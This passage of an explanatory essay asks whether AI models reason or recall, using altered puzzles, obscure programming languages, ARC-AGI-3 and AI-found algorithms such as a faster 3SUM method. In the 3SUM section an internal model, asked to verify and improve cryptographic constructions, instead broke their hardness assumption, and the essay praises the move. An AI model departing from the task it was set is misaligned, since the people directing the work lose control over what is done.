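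The effect looked larger on harder tasks. On those that would take a person one to four hours, the same agent's solve rate fell from 45% to 36%. But only 25 of these tasks remained, so two more successes would have raised the rate to 44%. The remaining tasks may also have been harder than the removed ones, because BenchChecker keeps tasks whose original fix is no longer in the project's code, and developers may be more likely to rewrite code that is difficult to get right.

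## What happens when a known problem is changed?

An evaluator who can't find out what a model has memorised can instead take a task the model does well and change it so that the usual answer no longer works, while keeping it about as difficult. The evaluator then compares the model's scores on the two versions. A model that works out its answers should do about equally well on both, while one that relies on recall should do worse on the altered version, often by giving the answer to the original.

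In ordinary arithmetic, 35 + 48 is 83. In base nine, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, the answer is 84, because 5 and 8 make one nine with four left over. The procedure of adding columns and carrying hasn't changed, but a model that has only memorised ordinary sums will answer 83.

The size of the drop can be used to estimate recall. Suppose a model can work out a share *s* of the problems and remembers the answers to a share *r* of the rest. It scores *s* + (1 − *s*)*r* on the original task. If the altered task is equally difficult and memory doesn't help with it, the model scores *s*. A fall from 90% to 60% would then mean that the model had remembered the answers to three-quarters of the problems it couldn't work out (0.3/0.4). If the altered task is also harder, this calculation overestimates recall. Many disputes about these tests are about whether the altered task was harder.

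### Changing the surface, the rules or the requirements

A surface change replaces the names or numbers in a problem but keeps the solution method the same. It exposes a model that repeats a memorized answer, but a model that has learned a template for that type of problem will still pass.

Changing a problem's rules, for example by switching to base nine, changes the operations themselves. This can reveal that a system relies on a template that works only under the usual conditions.

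Changing the requirements changes what counts as a good answer, as the switching delay did for the five jobs on two machines. Engineers meet this kind of change most often. It is also the hardest to control, because the new problem may need a different method, and then nobody can be sure that it is as difficult as the original.

### The early results

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks with altered rules. The models had to add in bases other than ten, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and work in "ThonPy", a fictional version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. Scores fell substantially on most tasks, and in arithmetic they sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

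A model might do badly because it misread the instruction, so the researchers added a simpler check for each task. For base nine, they asked which number follows a given one. The correct answer for 18, for example, is 20. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the altered tasks.

Greater difficulty doesn't explain the arithmetic results well either. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ordinary base 10 but rarer. That suggests familiarity mattered. However, the models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, and those that did better on the original tasks tended to do better on the altered ones. Wu, Qiu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

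Changing surface details also lowered scores. GSM-Symbolic (2024) generated new versions of school mathematics problems with different names and numbers. According to *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025), it argued that models' apparent reasoning might come from matching problems to their training data. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports that other researchers wrote new problems in the style of a popular mathematics test, and that some models scored up to 8% lower on them. A drop of that size suggests that memory inflated the models' original scores but didn't produce most of their correct answers.

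Planning puzzles seemed to give the clearest evidence of a limit. In Blocksworld, a model rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Researchers disguised the puzzle by replacing its vocabulary with unrelated words or random strings, without changing its logic. The language models of the time did poorly on the original version, and even the largest got almost nothing right on the disguised one.

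### An author who changed course

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 LessWrong post, used these failures to question whether language models were capable of general reasoning. It argued that a general reasoner wouldn't struggle with planning and scheduling problems that people find fairly straightforward, so the models' successes might be simple extensions of examples they had seen. If this limit was real and nobody could work around it, dangerous AGI was at least one significant breakthrough away, according to the post. It described the failures on disguised puzzles as the strongest evidence that making models larger would not remove this limit.

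OpenAI then released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and it did much better on both the plain and the disguised puzzles. The author added a note to the top of the post saying this result should move readers significantly towards thinking that language models can reason generally. That was the right response, because the author had treated failure on the disguised puzzles as the best evidence for a limit and so could not reasonably dismiss success on them.

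The original evidence also had faults. The author conceded in a footnote that the disguises were unnecessarily hard. One version had objects that "feast" other objects, and the random strings would have baffled most people too. A commenter found that, in a scheduling test cited in the post, the official solution to one meeting problem depended on a travel time missing from the prompt. Another problem required a 14-day trip with 5, 4 and 7 days in three cities, which adds up to 16 days unless each travel day counts for both cities. A model could fail by counting each travel day only once, as most people would.

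### Disguised puzzles today

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, repeated the experiment with much harder puzzles. They generated 360 new puzzles of eight types, so the models could not have seen the answers. In the disguised version, they replaced every meaningful name with a random string. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

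| Tasks solved, out of 360 | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a specialised planning program | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its successes, while GPT-5 lost 26%. By the calculation above, recall would account for at most about a tenth of the tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't work out and a quarter of those that GPT-5 couldn't. But the calculation assumes that memory doesn't help with the disguised tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning consistently identified four of the eight disguised puzzles, including Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid.

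Gemini 3.1 Pro's success doesn't seem to depend on knowing which puzzle it is solving. When the puzzles were disguised, it solved seven fewer tasks both on the four puzzles it recognised (97, down from 104) and on the four it never recognised (134, down from 141). It did use more reasoning on the disguised tasks, and on some it reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Some recent models are more robust than others. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested models on four older sets of planning puzzles, including a disguised Blocksworld. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the puzzles on average without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own than with the paper's planning method, which raised its score to 100% on three of the four sets.

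### New rules for arithmetic

*MATHEMAGIC* changes the rules of arithmetic in nine ways. For example, a plus sign may mean multiplication, or a constant may be added to every result. A program generates new questions for each test, so memorising them doesn't help. The model either gets the rule in words or has to infer it from examples.

GPT-5 scored 83.7% with the rule and no examples, and 87.7% with 512 examples and no rule. With neither, it scored 19.8%, because ordinary arithmetic sometimes gives the right answer (2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4). Qwen2.5 72B, an older open model, scored 81.7% with the rule alone but only 51.3% with 512 examples, so it could apply most of the rules but often couldn't work them out from the examples.

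O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether a symbol's old meaning interfered with learning a new one. They replaced the usual signs with letters, so a model saw "5 A 4" and had to work out from examples what A meant. Qwen2.5 72B got 99.6% right after 512 examples, but only about 44.5% when familiar signs had swapped meanings. The model had the same kind of rule to learn in both cases, so most of the gap must come from its habit of reading a plus sign as addition.

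This is good evidence that memory can interfere with reasoning, but it doesn't mean the model can't reason, since it did almost perfectly when the habit didn't interfere. People have similar difficulty naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test people, so we can't compare the size of the effect in the model and in people.

The same experiments also test another possible explanation for a drop in score, which is that the examples are ambiguous. If the only example is 5 + 4 = 20, the rule could be to multiply the numbers, or to add them and then add 11. When the researchers also accepted answers based on other rules that fitted the examples, GPT-5's score after a single example rose by 59 points. With 16 or more examples, accepting these answers made almost no difference.

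A model might also mistake a strange example for a typing error and answer the question it thinks the user meant. To test this, the researchers gave 64 examples, each following a different rule, to Qwen2.5 14B. On questions where ordinary arithmetic was wrong, it used ordinary arithmetic 44.5% of the time, compared with 14.5% when the examples were consistent. So it did not usually dismiss a consistent rule as noise. One odd requirement in an engineer's long request gives a model much less reason than consistent examples do to believe that the oddity is deliberate. If the model builds the usual version, it should have asked first, but it may have misjudged what the engineer wanted rather than failed to work out the design.

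### Obscure programming languages

Sharma and Chopra kept the problems the same and changed the programming language. They used 80 short exercises, such as adding two numbers or checking that brackets match, and asked for solutions in five languages that people invented mostly for fun. One of them, Brainfuck, has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. Programs in another, Shakespeare, read like plays. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had 684,596 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare.

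The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. No model solved more than 11.2% of them in any of the obscure languages, even with documentation and up to five attempts with feedback. But the designers of these languages made them awkward on purpose, and a skilled programmer who had to write Brainfuck without running it would also make many mistakes. The result therefore doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of difficulty.

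A follow-up three months later produced different results. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models work as agents that could edit files and run their programs any number of times. The researchers left out the fifth language because its programs ran too slowly. Both experiments included GPT-5.4.

| GPT-5.4's score | Best result from prompting | As an agent |
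|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% as an agent. Tools don't guarantee such a result. In an earlier trial reported on EsoLang-Bench's website, Codex solved only 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems with access to an interpreter.

The two best agents often wrote and debugged Python programs that generated Brainfuck code, instead of writing the Brainfuck directly. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck and passed every test. When the researchers banned generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus.

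Knowing the strategy was not enough to solve most of the problems. When Sharma and colleagues explained it in writing to a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model solved only 12 of the 80 problems. With a library of helper code, but no solutions, it solved 64. Sonnet could use the strategy once someone had built the difficult parts, which Opus had built for itself. The agents may have remembered this way of making an unfamiliar task familiar, since programmers have long written software that translates other languages into Brainfuck. But engineers also adapt to an awkward system by building tools for it, so the agents' work is a good sign of engineering ability even if the idea was old.

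In the same experiment, the six agents scored within 6.6 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, but 88 points separated the best from the worst on the obscure languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 24.7% on the obscure languages. An employer choosing an agent to work in a company's private programming language would learn little from the SWE-bench score. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 date from early 2026, and later models may have less trouble with unfamiliar languages.

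### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an experiment that changed the size of familiar puzzles but kept their rules. The best known of its four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 7 discs need 127 and 8 need 255.

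Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to almost zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they hadn't reached their output limit. Putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked generalisable reasoning and might face a fundamental barrier to it.

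Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the experiment for the models' failures. The largest Hanoi puzzles needed longer answers than the models could write. In River Crossing, where pairs of people have to share a boat, puzzles with six or more pairs can't be solved with a boat for three, yet the researchers had counted the models' attempts as failures. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve a 15-disc Hanoi puzzle, and they nearly always succeeded, though there were only a few trials.

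Lawsen was right about River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 discs. But they pointed out that the collapse came much earlier, at about 8 discs, where the first wrong move typically appeared after around 40 moves. Lawsen accepted that this was well within the length limits and suggested that the models had stopped early without needing to. Some answers did include a note about stopping to keep the answer short, which can explain an unfinished list but not a wrong move near the beginning.

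Occasional slips don't explain the collapse either. Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, which defends the Apple paper, notes that Claude got just under 80% of the 7-disc puzzles right and almost none of the 8-disc ones. If Claude had made independent slips at a constant rate, 80% accuracy over the 127 moves of a 7-disc puzzle would imply about 64% over the 255 moves of an 8-disc one, far more than it achieved.

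Writing the Tower of Hanoi program that Lawsen requested is weak evidence of reasoning, because the program is a standard exercise in programming courses and a model could recite it. Shojaee and colleagues made this point when they explained why they had not allowed tools. But their own test can fail someone who understands the method and loses track while writing out 255 moves. A fairer test would change a rule of the puzzle and ask for a program that solves the new version.

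Marcus concedes that many people also fail with 8 discs, but replies that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. This view of what AGI should be doesn't help decide whether the models were reasoning. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, gave Marcus a better answer when he pointed out that the models failed even when they only had to follow the steps in the prompt. People can fail at that too, usually from boredom or poor memory, but Marcus thinks such failures are less excusable in a computer.

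The comparison between puzzles gives some evidence that familiarity mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could nearly always solve a 31-move Hanoi puzzle but failed an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. Lawsen argues that each move in Hanoi is easy to choose, whereas other puzzles require a search. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment can't separate them because the puzzles differ in more than familiarity.

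Later models have weakened the claim of a fundamental barrier. In the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for a puzzle about lifts without using tools, whereas a 10-disc Hanoi puzzle needs 1,023 moves. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 31 of 45 disguised Blocksworld tasks, from a set whose largest puzzles had hundreds of blocks.

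## What do results on new problems show?

A changed puzzle still resembles the original, so memory may help a model even when the usual answer is wrong. If nobody had solved a problem when developers trained the model, the model can recall methods but not the answer. Solving such a problem therefore rules out simple recall, but how much more it shows depends on how much the model has practiced problems of the same type.

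### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come with no explanation. A player has to try actions to see what they do, work out the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve every game. The test's makers watched about 500 members of the public play and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's own system. The setups differ in what the model keeps from one request to the next. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chose to write, so if it discovers what a switch does but doesn't write that down, it may have to discover it again. The adapted setup keeps the model's earlier reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, and condenses it when it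 gets long.

Astra could evidently work out almost all the games, but often lost track when it had to rely on its notes. It scored at least 96.7% with the adapted setup at every level of reasoning effort, including none, but only 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard setup.

The higher score is the fairer comparison with people, because human players remember what happened between moves. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard setup too. The lower score is also a useful warning for engineering, because an agent that maintains a system for months will probably have to rely on notes at some point, and someone has to judge what is worth writing down.

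With the adapted setup, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. The measure matters because Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning. However, it counts only moves in the game, not how much the model reasoned between moves or how much it had practised on other games.

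Practice could explain part of the recent progress, since some of the games are public and companies could build similar ones for training. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. The adapted setup accounts for some of that jump, but even Astra's 62.7% is about eight times the July score.

ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it hasn't changed its standard. Its reason is that the games are small and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a fixed goal. But a customer who wants a scheduler may change the goal halfway through or want two incompatible things.

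### An algorithm that experts thought impossible

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points, and the standard method takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of work had produced only slight improvements, and many computer scientists came to believe that no algorithm could lower either exponent. They used these two hypotheses to argue that many other problems were also hard.

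*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses in October with algorithms that take about *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps. Nobody will rewrite software because of this, since for a list of a million numbers the new 3SUM exponent saves only about 1% of the steps, before counting the algorithm's extra overhead. The result matters because much of a field had relied on the hypotheses being true.

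The central algorithm computes selected entries of the product of two matrices (tables of numbers), one with *N* rows and *D* columns and the other with *D* rows and *N* columns, where *D* is much smaller than *N*. The product has *N*² entries, of which only *N*²/√*D* are wanted. Computing those one at a time takes about *N*²√*D* operations, and the fast methods for the whole product take slightly more than *N*². The new algorithm starts from one of those fast methods, which Don Coppersmith published in 1982, and skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. If *D* is small enough, that leaves about *N*²/*D*^0.063 operations, less than one for each entry of the full product. Researchers already knew how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into this kind of problem, because they had used those conversions to show that the matrix problem was hard.

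Claude found the algorithm after an Anthropic employee asked an internal research model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depended on a related problem being hard. Instead, the model found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical cases and then for all of them. It wrote 16 million tokens without any human input. An engineer asked to strengthen a system ought to notice if it can be broken, and the model did something similar.

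Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the algorithm, replaced one of Claude's steps with known results, and derived further consequences. Much of their work went into making the proof understandable. An Anthropic model then checked the main results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

Recall is a poor explanation for this result, because the literature supported the opposite conclusion. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from two years earlier, whose author calls both hypotheses widely believed and agrees with them. A model that repeated what it had read would have answered that such an algorithm probably didn't exist.

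The idea's originality is harder to judge. The ingredients were decades old, and Vassilevska Williams had come close to combining them. She had suspected for years that some related conjectures were false and had tried the same general approach with different matrix identities. A student, Shyan Akmal, wrote up further failed attempts in 2023, but they never published the notes.

After seeing Claude's proof, she gave two public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the old notes, Coppersmith's paper and the paper that stated the conjectures. Both models refuted the conjectures in under half an hour, and each produced the key algorithm after one more prompt. Without the notes, neither model succeeded in three attempts. So the hard part for the public models was finding the approach, which a human had to supply, whereas the internal model found it without the notes. When the public models reached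 the final conclusion, they expressed doubt about it because it contradicted what everyone believed.

Other researchers have already built on the result. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different 3SUM algorithm that takes only about five pages to explain. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (Fischer, 2026) points out that the evidence that many geometric problems are hard no longer holds, so researchers must now look for faster algorithms or new evidence of hardness.

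### Spanning trees

Suppose an engineer has a price for each possible cable between data centres and wants the cheapest set that connects all the centres. This is the minimum spanning tree problem. A simple method is to go through the cables from cheapest to most expensive and buy each one that doesn't close a loop. But sorting the cables by price takes more than linear time, meaning it grows faster than the number of cables.

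Researchers had known since 1995 of an algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree in linear time on average by making random choices. The best guarantee without randomness, from 2000, was linear time multiplied by a factor that grows extremely slowly and never exceeds about 4 in practice. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), by Junkai Song, Sanjeev Khanna and Aaron Putterman, removed that factor. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified, simplified and clarified its work.

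In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm for this problem that they proved was as fast as any possible one, up to a constant factor, although nobody could say how fast that was. If the model's algorithm relies only on comparing prices, as the classic problem requires, then the 2002 algorithm must take linear time as well. Engineers would have had a linear-time method for 24 years without being able to prove that it was linear, and the model would have added knowledge about the problem more than a faster program.

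Neither this result nor the one on 3SUM tested the ability to decide what customers need. Both problems were stated exactly, and anyone who solved them would know it.

### How often do models succeed?

A release by OpenAI on 6 October 2026 gives some idea of how often a model fails, which famous successes don't show. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372. The model fully solved about 234 of the 372 (63%) and solved special cases of another 27%. It therefore fully solved roughly 6% of the problems it attempted.

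A 6% success rate on problems that had defeated specialists is strong evidence that the AI was not just recalling answers, though the same rate would be terrible on school exercises. The failures are weak evidence against general intelligence, since any one mathematician would fail on nearly all of these problems.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That was more than had been resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The ranking favours problems that many people write about, which also have the largest literature for a model to draw on, so the result is weaker evidence about obscure problems with few published ideas.

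Counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying enormous numbers of cases, made up only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results humans achieved over the previous decade.

Another suspicion is that models only combine existing ideas, which fits the 3SUM result fairly well but fits the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture less well. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, says that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". The code is a mathematical object on which the proof depends. Moshkovitz also found the paper horribly written and thought a more natural code might work too. Some of the strangeness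 may therefore come from poor explanation, but she knew the existing codes and didn't recognise this one.

### When the new solution was an old paper

People easily mistake finding a published solution for discovering a new one. In October 2025, a year before that release, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists those problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved them, and Weil deleted the announcement.

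Finding those papers was useful, since Bloom had missed them. But it was a literature search and gave no evidence that GPT-5 could have solved the problems itself.

Proof checkers such as Lean can't prevent this mistake, because they check whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new. Someone has to search the literature, preferably a specialist who knows what other names the problem might have appeared under. The mathematician Terence Tao helps maintain a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems that separates new solutions from those for which people later found an earlier proof.

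Novelty is much easier to establish for a famous problem. If someone had published a faster algorithm for 3SUM in 1995, it would have invalidated hundreds of later arguments, and specialists would have noticed. An old solution to a minor problem that three people have studied could go unnoticed in a conference volume for decades.

Knowing what information the model had also helps in judging a result. If the prompt contains the main idea, or the model finds that idea online during the run, the proof may still be new, but the model did less of the work than it appears. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the task and the lack of human input in the session that produced the 3SUM algorithm. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the 372 results, along with summaries of the model's attempts at the same ten, so outsiders can't judge how much help the model had with the rest.

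### A model that has never heard of relativity

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed testing a model on a problem whose solution it could not have seen. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

Much of the material was available by then. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and had argued that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds (each 1/3,600 of a degree) per century more than Newton's theory predicts.

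General relativity accounts for that figure. It predicts an extra turn on each orbit of

6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)),

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the sun's mass, *c* is the speed of light, and *a* and *e* describe the size and shape of the orbit. For Mercury this is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians, and over the planet's 415 orbits in a century it adds up to 43 arcseconds. But a model could have read the number 43 in an astronomy book and adjusted its theory to fit.

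The bending of starlight by the sun would make a better check. In 1911 Einstein published a prediction of 0.83 arcseconds, but the finished theory gives about 1.75. A model that relied on recall would repeat the 1911 figure. To get the correct one, it would have to recognize that Einstein's 1911 calculation had left something out.

Researchers have begun to train models on old texts, though on a much smaller scale than Hassabis's test would need. In 2025 a group at the University of Zurich described Ranke-4B, a family of models with training cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. The version with the 1913 cutoff doesn't recognise the name Adolf Hitler. This shows that developers can keep later knowledge out reasonably well, but the group built the models to study history, not to make discoveries.

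A closer test of reasoning came from talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on English texts from before 1931. Its training data contained almost nothing about programming, since digital computers didn't exist yet. Given some examples of Python in its prompt, it could write a few very short programs. In one case, it was given a function that encoded a message by shifting letters, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This was a small change, but the model had to understand that decoding reverses encoding. Most of its correct programs were about as simple, and it did far worse than a similar model trained on the modern web.

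Michael Hla tried something closer to Hassabis's test by training a small model on texts from before 1900 and describing famous physics experiments to it. The model sometimes wrote that light comes in definite quantities of energy, a founding idea of quantum theory. Hla thought the model was too small for real reasoning, and writing one correct sentence is much easier than developing a theory.

These experiments also show how hard it is to keep modern knowledge out. A few texts written after 1930 slipped into Talkie's training data, so the model had some information about later events. A reprint of an old book may have a modern introduction, for example. Developers often use a current model to teach a new one how to answer questions, which can pass on modern ideas. The person who writes the prompt knows the answer and may choose exactly the facts that lead to it.

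Passing Hassabis's test under proper controls would be very strong evidence of reasoning. A failure would mean little, because almost every generally intelligent person would fail too. Einstein needed about eight years, and hardly anyone else was close. There is also much less text from before 1911 than developers use to train current models.

### Does the skill fade outside the trained domains?

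The results on open problems show that models do more than retrieve stored solutions. No stored solution existed for 3SUM, and the closest ideas were in unpublished notes. A sceptic can accept this and still deny that the models are generally intelligent.

The sceptic argues that learning to predict text gives a model enormous knowledge but only a modest ability to adapt to something unfamiliar. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then makes it very good at the kinds of work for which developers can produce practice tasks. On this view, a model can solve problems in those areas that nobody has solved before, but elsewhere it has only the weaker ability it gained from predicting text.

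On this view, a model that solves an open problem in mathematics finds an answer nobody knew, but it has already practised proving things on a vast scale, which is possible because a computer can check a proof. Its success would show that practice generalises within mathematics, but leave open whether it helps a model run a project or advise a customer.

Several results fit the argument. The models METR tested did much worse on tasks that needed judgment than on checkable ones. Agents with nearly equal scores on ordinary Python bugs were 88 points apart in obscure programming languages. According to ARC Prize, Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. The AGI Society lists Astra at 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld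 2.0, which tests everyday computer use. Most office workers would find OSWorld far easier than FrontierMath, but the two tests have different scoring rules, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

One reply is that models learn some skills from checkable tasks that are useful everywhere, such as breaking a problem into parts and catching their own mistakes. Even a small gain in these skills matters a great deal in long tasks, where small error rates add up. Successive Claude models have become better at the video game Pokémon, apparently without training on it. Sceptics answer that the web is full of Pokémon guides and that the game limits how far a player can go wrong. Those are fair points, and a company's software project lacks both the guides and the limits.

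Defenders also point out that people need practice. A student who has written only short essays usually struggles with a thesis. But the student may need only one or two long projects to learn how to manage them, while a model may need thousands of practice tasks. The disagreement is about how much experience a system needs in a new area, so the defenders' best evidence is Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3, where it needed fewer moves than most people to learn games it had not seen. The sceptic has to explain this by practice on similar games, and outsiders don't know how much of that Astra had.

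A third reply is that the limit may not matter for long. AI systems can help build practice tasks for more and more kinds of work, so the trained areas will keep growing. This is a good answer for an employer, who doesn't care whether a model's skill comes from general ability or from training on that job. But anyone who gives it concedes the sceptic's main point about intelligence, because a system that needs new training for every occupation resembles the collection of special-purpose systems that Nilsson warned about.

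### An experiment that could decide

The two sides predict different results if developers leave a whole field out of a model's practice. Suppose a company trains two copies of a model. One practises checkable tasks in every available field, and the other practises the same amount but skips chip design and related fields. Both copies then attempt new chip-design problems.

Suppose the model solved 20% of these problems before any practice, and the copy that practised chip design now solves 80%. If the copy that practised elsewhere solves 70%, practice elsewhere produced 50 of the 60 points of improvement, and the skill is mostly general. If it solves 30%, practice elsewhere produced only 10 of the 60 points, and the sceptic is mostly right. A company could measure the real numbers.

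A harder version would withhold the subject completely, including from the model's training text. The developers could then give the model one good textbook and unlimited time, and assign it the work of a junior research assistant. This would test whether the model can learn a new field, as most professionals can, without requiring it to match Einstein, as Hassabis's test does.

Only the AI companies can run these experiments, because nobody else controls the training, but outsiders can watch how models score when a new kind of test appears. If models do well on the first day, before any company could have built practice tasks like it, their ability is probably general. If they score badly at first and improve quickly once companies have had time to practise, the sceptic's explanation is more plausible. ARC Prize is working on its next generation of benchmarks, and the first scores on them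 will be more informative than the record scores that follow.
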